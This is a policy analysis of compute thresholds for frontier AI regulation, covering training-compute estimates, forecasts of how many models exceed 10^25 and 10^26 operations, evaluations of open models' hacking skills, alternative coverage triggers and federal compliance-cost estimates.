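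No model has a published compute estimate above 10^27 operations, although the hardware for such a run exists. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it could perform 10^27 operations in about 19 days. An agency shouldn't enter zero models for that cutoff just because nobody has announced one above it.

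### How Epoch AI estimates compute that companies don't publish

If a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it trained on, Epoch AI can estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token. If the developer discloses the number and type of chips and the length of the run, Epoch AI can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. For Mistral Large, it estimated compute from the reported training cost and a cloud provider's prices.

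For many closed language models none of this is available, so the researchers infer compute from test scores. For each test, they fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to performance, using models whose compute they know. They then find the amount of compute on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and take the median across the tests.

The method was tested by hiding the compute of known models one at a time and estimating it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Errors this large can put a model on the wrong side of a cutoff. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above it.

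Test scores are even less useful for estimating the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when they answer and so score better than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI judges these models' training compute from the model they probably build on and the hardware their developer owns. It placed the video generators Sora and Veo above 10^25 FLOP because they outperformed a Meta model just under that figure.

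The researchers rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and called ten speculative. In the wider database, Epoch AI uses "speculative" for figures that may be up to 30 times too high or too low. The researchers also found 22 models that they believed were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out, so the count for mid-2025 could have been as high as 55 even if no new models were found. Developers know their own compute far more precisely, so the agency could improve its analysis a good deal by asking them before it proposes the rule.

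### How fast the frontier moves away from a fixed cutoff

According to Epoch AI's latest measurement, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years.

| Growth per year | Time until the frontier is ten times higher |
|---|---|
| 6× | 15 months |
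| 5× (central estimate) | 17 months |
| 4× | 20 months |
| 2.5× | 30 months |

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a cutoff of 10^26 was about a fifth of the largest known training run. If the largest run has stayed on its trend of fivefold growth a year, the same cutoff is now about a fiftieth of it and will be about a five-hundredth by May 2028 if the trend continues. The FRONTIER Act's reviews come at least every two years, so at that rate the largest run would grow up to 25-fold between reviews.

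The bottom row of the table shows what would happen if frontier training grew only as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Growth could slow toward that rate for two reasons. First, about a third of past growth came from longer training runs, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Second, the top labs have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once they use most of those chips, their growth will depend more directly on how many the world makes.

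The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which lowers the cost of reaching a fixed cutoff. If rental prices follow, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $140 million today will cost about $42 million in three years, and a run of 10^25 will fall from $14 million to about $4 million. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes nearly six years, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows tenfold in 17 months. A fixed cutoff will therefore be well below the frontier long before an ordinary startup can afford to cross it.

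### Forecasts to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed public forecast by cutoff. It uses Epoch AI's set of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used, state of the art or expensive to train. About 450 entries had compute estimates. The paper fits its forecast to the 296 of these from 2017 to 2023 and leaves out 2024 because the database was still incomplete for that year.

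Their method first projects the total computing power that the world will devote to AI, then divides it among models.

1. They assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth in their historical data, and 3.4, from a forecast by Romeo Dean. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight and acknowledge that the choice is subjective.
2. They assign 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
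3. They assume that the largest run takes between roughly 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, which fixes its size.
4. They divide the training compute among size classes by the pattern of past years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of it, and the next class down took about 9%.
5. They draw random models in each class until its compute runs out, count those above each cutoff, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

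The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Cutoff | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The counts in each row are close to those in the row above from two years earlier. For example, the median is 45 models above 10^25 at the end of 2025 and 47 above 10^26 at the end of 2027. On this forecast, choosing 10^26 over 10^25 delays the same growth in coverage by about two years. An agency that compared the two cutoffs only in the year the rule began would overstate the lasting difference between them.

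The forecast did well in its first few months. It estimated 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. Linear interpolation gives 34 in mid-2025, when Epoch AI counted 33. The count above 10^26 was two, slightly below the midpoint of three or four. The world's stock of AI computing power has also grown slightly faster than the 2.25-fold a year Dean used as an input. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported 2.6-fold growth over the past year. Half a year of counts is a short test of a four-year forecast, so an agency should recount from the current database before relying on the later columns.

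Kumar and Manning also ran their model on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that the intervals are reliable, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest because they had set the model's parameters using data from the same years.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starts from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but 80 a year later, compared with their 47. By 2030 it projects 235 models in its central estimate, 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. The two forecasts use quite different methods, and both show a fixed cutoff soon covering many more models, though their counts differ considerably.

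Both forecasts probably undercount models far below the frontier, since those are less likely to be notable enough for the database. Epoch AI warns that the true total two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times its projection. Its projection also doesn't account for the effect of regulation, although a developer might well stop training at 9 × 10^25 to avoid a cutoff of 10^26. And it includes only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one model.

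None of these figures is a forecast of the number of companies, which Epoch AI listed as future work. The mid-2025 list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the 81 models forecast above 10^26 for 2028 would come from about 30 developers worldwide. But the ratio could easily rise if the leading labs release models more often, or fall if new companies enter.

### Relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning also tested cutoffs that move with the largest training run to date. A cutoff that includes every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The median would be 6 to 8 with a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 with a factor of about 32.

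The counts for the relative threshold are new models each year, whereas those for fixed cutoffs are cumulative. Subtracting the previous year's median gives roughly 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The relative threshold covers 15 in each of those years. Compared with the 10^26 cutoff, it would make little difference to the agency's workload in 2026 but would more than halve it by 2028.

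The median stays steady largely because of the method. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of the year's training compute, the middle of the assumed range, and the average model in the top class is 0.4 times as large as the biggest. The top class has 90% of the compute, so it contains about 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4), or 14 models. Total compute cancels out, so the count stays the same every year as long as the assumed shares do. The actual shares vary. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and the 90% intervals for 2025 to 2028 run from 6 to 35. For 2030, Epoch AI's scenarios range from 3 to 56 notable models within a factor of ten.

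The agency's workload would be steadier, but companies would be less certain whether the rule will cover them. A developer planning a run two years ahead would have to guess how much compute its rivals will use for training. At fourfold yearly growth the cutoff rises 16-fold in that time, and at sixfold growth 36-fold. The uncertainty is fairly mild in one respect, because the largest run to date can never shrink. The cutoff can therefore only rise, and a model too small to be covered when training starts will not become covered before it ends. The more likely loss is that a company hires staff and auditors for duties that then lapse.

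The agency could limit the guesswork by fixing the cutoff for a set period. Kumar and Manning give the example of a three-month window, with the cutoff based on the largest model at the start. Many frontier training runs now last longer than that, so the rule would also need to hold each run to the cutoff in force on the day it began.

Two other problems are harder to fix. If the cutoff is one tenth of the largest run, publishing it reveals the size of that run, which companies now treat as a secret. A single enormous run could also exempt every other developer. If one developer trained at 10^28 FLOP while its closest rivals stayed at 5 × 10^26, the cutoff would rise to 10^27 and cover only that developer. A ranking would avoid this second problem. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released, and a rule using that definition would still cover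 other models however far ahead the leader was.

A third option is a cutoff that rises on a published schedule, such as fivefold every year. Companies could plan around it, and no developer's run would affect another's duties. But the cutoff could rise too fast if growth in training compute slows. If it started at a tenth of the largest run and rose fivefold a year while the largest run grew only 2.5-fold, it would exceed the largest run in a little over three years and cover nobody.

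All of these designs stop covering older kinds of model as the frontier advances. That is sensible if a model's danger depends on whether it is ahead of everyone else's models, but a mistake if the danger depends on what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates thought it too weak, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. The draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall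 St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, October 17, 2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, when he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed cutoff, and argued that well-funded labs could absorb the costs more easily than small developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

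He is right that 10^25 is far below the frontier. The gap is a factor of 50 if Grok 4 is still the largest run and about 500 if growth has stayed on trend. But the counts don't support "most of Silicon Valley", at least for this decade. Only seven American developers had trained models above 10^25 by mid-2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. At 2.75 models per developer, the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would come from about 60 developers worldwide. Multiplying by four to account for models missing from the database gives about 240 developers, many of them outside the United States, while Silicon Valley has thousands of startups.

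His claim is harder to dismiss because he included the word "eventually." If nobody raised the cutoff, a run of 10^25 operations might cost little more than $1 million by the early 2030s, which many startups could afford. He would also be right much sooner if the law counted the original training run against companies that fine-tune someone else's model, as the FRONTIER Act arguably does.

A company size test would also change how many developers each cutoff covers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a framework for federal law that the company proposed in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework applied the 10^25 cutoff only to developers that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. If the leaked bill kept that condition, startups would be exempt however cheap training became. The choice between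 10^25 and 10^26 would then have much less effect on the number of companies covered, because a developer that spends $1 billion on AI research can usually afford a $140 million run. If the bill dropped the condition, small firms would be exempt only if their models fell below the compute cutoff.

Anthropic's reply dealt with other complaints. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the company's framework into legislative language. In the statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended or offered to revisit its terms on overriding state law, blocking dangerous models and how much harm counts as catastrophic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 20 that the company would revise the text.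 Anthropic's reason for wanting a lower cutoff probably dates from 2025, when it endorsed California's SB 53 and called 10^26 an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models.

Raising the draft's cutoff to 10^26 would meet Sacks's objection for a while. But by Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a 10^26 cutoff would cover as many models at the end of 2028 as a 10^25 cutoff covers now.

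## Tests of whether training compute tracks capability and risk

The number of models above a cutoff mostly affects what the rule costs. The rule's benefits depend on how much of the danger comes from those models. A cutoff can cover harmless models, whose developers then pay for tests and audits that prevent no harm. It can also leave out dangerous ones, so the rule prevents less harm than the agency predicted. Lowering the cutoff leaves out fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones.

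A cutoff of 10^25 operations can cover a weaker model while exempting a stronger one. Of two models released in 2024, it would cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but not DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was trained with about a tenth as many. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* calls DeepSeek V3 the best open pretrained model of its time.

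More training generally makes a model more capable, and some capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, make it more dangerous. But risk also depends on the developer's safeguards and on who can use the model. Most measurements so far concern the link between compute and capability, and only a few test dangerous abilities directly.

### The 2024 argument over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds in 2024, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and co-authors at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar case. Their reasons are mostly practical. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a special exemption.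 And it correlates with capability well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo and co-authors would use compute only as a first filter, followed by evaluations, and they want a way to update the threshold.

They also acknowledge that capability doesn't rise as smoothly as compute. Early GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. That explanation does little to ease safety concerns, because a cyberattack also either succeeds or fails.

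Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against fixed thresholds in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was that extra computing after training can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

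Few defenders of thresholds claimed that compute was a precise measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts Heim and Koessler among those who favour thresholds if regulators use them well, and describes a middle group who would combine compute with measures closer to risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and wanted regulators to be able to change both the metric and the number. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on ever larger initial training runs would become less effective if companies found other ways to improve their models. Researchers have since measured several of the effects in dispute.

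### How much of a model's ability compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression separates the effects of training compute, release period and developer, and attributes the remaining variation in scores to the individual model. By the paper's estimate, a model that answers half the questions correctly would answer about 69% correctly if trained with ten times the compute.

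Compute explained only 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. The two common legal cutoffs, 10^25 and 10^26, are only a factor of ten apart, so a model just above the higher cutoff could easily be weaker than one just above the lower.

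Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which is good evidence for using compute as a filter. But they get that figure by breaking down the scores of the best model in each period, such as Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, so it doesn't mean that compute ranks the leading models correctly. The figure also assumes that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27, more than 60 times Epoch AI's rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. If Epoch AI's estimate is more accurate, compute explains less of frontier performance than the paper suggests.

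According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The article also reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-4 took about as much compute as GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch AI puts at 2.2 × 10^25, most of those models were below the usual American cutoff of 10^26.

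Training compute can therefore distinguish a frontier model from one trained with a thousandth as much. It is much less reliable for distinguishing models within a factor of ten of each other, which is the comparison an agency most needs when choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Developers need less training compute each year to reach the same performance. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data probably account for much of it.

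*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of between threefold and fourfold a year.

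Some newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each capability level with the least compute so far. Its weighted average is a 60-fold fall each year, though the median across capability levels is closer to 16-fold.

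Anson Ho reviews these figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their compute secret, and tests become too easy before anyone can use them to compare models many years apart. Different statistical assumptions can change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

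An agency worried about missing dangerous models should focus mainly, as MIRI does, on the model that reaches a given capability with the least training compute. One efficient developer below the cutoff is enough to defeat the rule's purpose, however much compute the average developer needs. But tracking the lowest-compute models is also the noisiest method, because each trend line is based on only a handful of models.

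Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations when the capability first appears, and the compute needed then falls by a factor of r each year. It will fall to 10^25 operations after ln 10 / ln r years. If r is 3, that is 2.1 years, or 25 months. The starting date in the table is February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26.

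| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Time to fit under 10^25 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's interval | 40 months | June 2028 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, rounded | 25 months | March 2027 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | May 2026 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 12 months | February 2026 |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months | September 2025 |

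These dates assume a capability that needed exactly 10^26 operations to train. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, so if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained with less than 10^25 operations wouldn't match its abilities until August 2028.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro suggests that threefold may be too slow for hacking skills. According to *DeepSeek V4*, the model uses 49 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to at least 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under 10^25, before any later training. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Grok 3.

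If Grok 3, the first 10^26 model, was no better at hacking than Opus 4.5, then the compute needed to match Grok 3's hacking skill fell to about 10^25 operations by April 2026, 14 months later, or about sevenfold a year. This estimate rests on one model and one skill. Later training may also have taken V4-Pro's total above 10^25, though it would still be far below a cutoff of 10^26.

The fall could slow if training runs stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that a few improvements account for most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023, and that they help more at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern model design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 relative to an older design at 10^15 operations, and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that is right, developers with little compute benefit less from the same methods. But the experiments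 stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, so it provides little evidence about cutoffs of 10^25 or 10^26.

The rate also determines how long the benefit of a lower cutoff lasts. Choosing 10^25 instead of 10^26 keeps a given capability covered for another 25 months if the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year, but only another 12 months if it falls tenfold. A threshold set relative to the largest training run loses coverage even sooner. If that threshold rises fivefold a year while the compute needed falls threefold, the ratio between them grows 15-fold every year.

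### Training after the initial run

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it through further training, called post-training. Post-training increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good results.

Until recently, the initial training run for most models used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new methods for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training. In its example, a developer using the new methods spends $20 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would otherwise have taken $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute could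 grow tenfold every four months, but it expected that pace to last little more than a year because post-training would soon make up much of the total compute.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the resources used to develop one family of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of total compute (excluding the generation of training data in advance). Post-training can take a much larger share. The coding-software company Cursor built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot (Cursor, *Composer 2.5*). *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own post-training used 85% of the total compute.

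At 85% of the total, Cursor's share of the compute was more than five times that of the original run, which would easily make Cursor the provider of a modified model under the European Commission's one-third test. A federal rule that counted only the initial run would miss most of the compute behind Composer. Pistillo and co-authors point out that published estimates usually count only the initial run and that there is no agreed standard for what to include, whereas the EU includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Including post-training would add little paperwork for companies, which have their own records, but it would make outside estimates even less reliable.

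### Computing at answer time

A model can also do better on a hard problem by using more compute to answer it. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites two estimates that using 1,000 times more compute at answer time improves performance about as much as using 100 times more in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites another estimate, which equates a tenfold increase at answer time with ten to 100 times more training compute. By these estimates, a model needs roughly three to 30 times more compute per answer to match one with ten times its training compute.

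Letting a model use more tokens can greatly improve its results on tests of dangerous abilities. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found a similar problem in the cybersecurity test CTI-REALM. A model that ran out of messages scored zero for the whole task, including the parts it had completed. The researchers removed the effect of the message limit and tested 26 models. The two best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched or beat the two strongest closed ones.

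*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches duties to the compute a model uses to answer. Such duties would be hard to write into a rule for developers, because users decide how much compute to use after the model is released. An agency can still account for this compute by requiring tests at a budget that a serious attacker could afford. That budget needn't be very large. UK AISI estimated that a simulated network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens costs about $85 using Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

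### How soon open models catch up on dangerous skills

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards. If open models soon match the best closed models, a rule that covers only the leading developers may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by just a few months.

In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from those suited to technically minded novices to those that need deep expertise. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.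 In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open model four to seven months behind the frontier can complete tasks about half to a third as long as frontier models can.

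The gap can also widen suddenly. Two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved far faster than the earlier trend. In July and August, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's new open model with the leaders:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
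| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the program it attacked, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended ones by itself, once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

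There is less evidence on biology. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed frontier models in general capabilities.

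An agency shouldn't treat these lags as direct measures of harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that AISI published no model-by-model breakdown for its 2025 range, and that the time between two releases differs from the time attackers take to switch models or defenders take to fix their systems. The lags don't measure compute either. V4-Pro is useful because DeepSeek disclosed enough to estimate the compute used in its initial training run. Without similar disclosures for the other open models, an agency can't tell how many of them a given cutoff would miss.

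Much smaller models can also do harm, but a lower compute threshold is a poor way to address that harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, including protein research, spam detection and transcribing customer calls. Controls strict enough to block the harmful uses would have disrupted many ordinary ones.

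### Other ways to decide which models a rule covers

An agency could base coverage on what a model can do, how many people use it, or how close it is to the best models. It could also let officials choose which models to cover. The table compares these options with a compute cutoff.

| Trigger | Cost to administer | Harmless models likely to be covered | Dangerous models likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
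| Compute cutoff | Low, since developers know their compute | Old or inefficient large models | Efficient models below the cutoff |
| Capability tests | High, since experts must design and run them | Models that do better on tests than in practice | Models tested with too little effort or too small a budget |
| Number of users | Low for online services, high for downloadable models | Popular models with few dangerous abilities | Models with few users, or used only inside a company |
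| Official designation | Moderate to high for each model | Few, if officials have good evidence | Models that officials overlook or reach too late |
| Lag behind the best models | Moderate, since someone must keep ranking models | Good general models without dangerous skills | Older models that are still dangerous |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks dangerous-capability tests as the most accurate and most expensive measure, followed by ordinary benchmarks and then compute. Most of the expense of testing is paying the experts who build realistic tests and get the best performance out of each model. Ten runs of AISI's network attack test cost $850 in computing, at $85 each, so testing all of the roughly 50 models forecast to be trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 would take less than $50,000 of computing.

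Tests are more likely to understate danger than to exaggerate it. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A developer that would face heavier duties after a high score has even less reason to make that effort, which is an argument for independent testers. The agency also has to choose a passing score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but reports large uncertainties in the numbers behind it. For biology, it reports that experts have yet to estimate how much a model would help at each stage of an attack.

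User numbers are a reasonable measure of risk for harms that grow with the size of the audience. They are a poor measure for catastrophic misuse, because a single user may be enough to cause it, and developers can't reliably count the users of a model that anyone can copy. They are also unavailable until after release, when an open model can no longer be recalled.

Designation, which the EU already uses alongside its 10^25 presumption, lets officials add models that the threshold wrongly leaves out and exempt those it wrongly covers. But Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office has the staff to examine every general-purpose model, so he expects the compute number to matter more in practice than the law suggests. Designation works best when there are a few well-known developers, and would miss more models as the number of developers grew.

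*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition would probably include DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was about five months behind on AISI's short tasks, even though its initial training run used less than a tenth of the compute in the American cutoff. However, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify. The answer could also depend on the test, since a model could be ten months behind on short tasks and 14 months behind on network attacks. A model would also stop qualifying once it fell more than a year behind, even if it could still help someone build a weapon.

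Combining a compute cutoff with capability tests could avoid some of these errors. Every developer of a model above 10^25 operations might have to report its compute and run a standard set of tests, with audits and other expensive duties only for models that score highly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Officials could also designate an unusually capable model below the cutoff. For most of the extra models, the lower cutoff would then add the cost of testing but not of a full safety programme. An agency could analyse this as a separate option under Circular A-4, but it couldn't adopt it under the July FRONTIER Act, because that bill fixes coverage by compute and allows no cutoff below 10^26.

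## Official estimates of what compliance costs

The Commerce Department has estimated the cost of two proposed duties related to frontier AI, both in 2024. In January it proposed that compute providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, and in September it proposed that developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Renting the chips for such a run costs roughly $140 million, and each estimate is well under 1% of that per company. But Commerce counted little except staff time spent on paperwork, so the estimates are a poor guide to what the audits and safety frameworks in the 2026 bills would cost.

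### Reports on large training runs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, published the September proposal in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The same would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training, security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

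BIS thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It estimated their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year and gave no hourly wage or dollar total.

Commerce's January proposal gives suitable hourly rates of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, which are average US wages doubled to cover benefits and overhead. At those rates, 5,000 hours cost $590,000 to $785,000. If 15 companies share the work, each spends about 333 hours and $39,000 to $52,000 a year. AI researchers are paid far more than the average manager, but even at $500 an hour, each company would spend $167,000, or 0.12% of the cost of a 10^26 training run.

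BIS didn't need a dollar figure for the AI reports because it planned to collect them under an existing paperwork clearance for its surveys of American industry. According to a Federal Register notice, that clearance covers 28,000 respondents and 308,000 hours a year, at a total annual cost to the public of $0. That figure presumably excludes staff time, which would come to $36 million a year at $118 an hour. The AI reports would have taken about 30 times as long per company as the average survey under the clearance.

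The September estimate can't show how cost changes with the compute cutoff. Its range of zero to 15 companies combines those with large training runs and those with large clusters, and the first model known to Epoch AI to have used more than 10^26 operations came out five months later. BIS therefore probably included most of the companies because of their clusters or their plans. It expected the number of companies to grow with the industry unless Commerce raised the thresholds, but it made no forecast.

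### Identity checks by compute providers

The Department of Commerce (2024) had published a much fuller analysis in January. It broke the work into seven tasks, estimated the hours and wages for each, and multiplied by the number of companies. It spread one-off costs, such as designing an identity-checking programme, over ten years. At a 7% discount rate, its highest total was more than 600 times its lowest.

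| | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a programme | 20 | 1,837 | 92 |
| Average yearly cost for each | $13,800 | $93,500 | 7 |
| Total yearly cost | $277,000 | $171.7 million | 621 |

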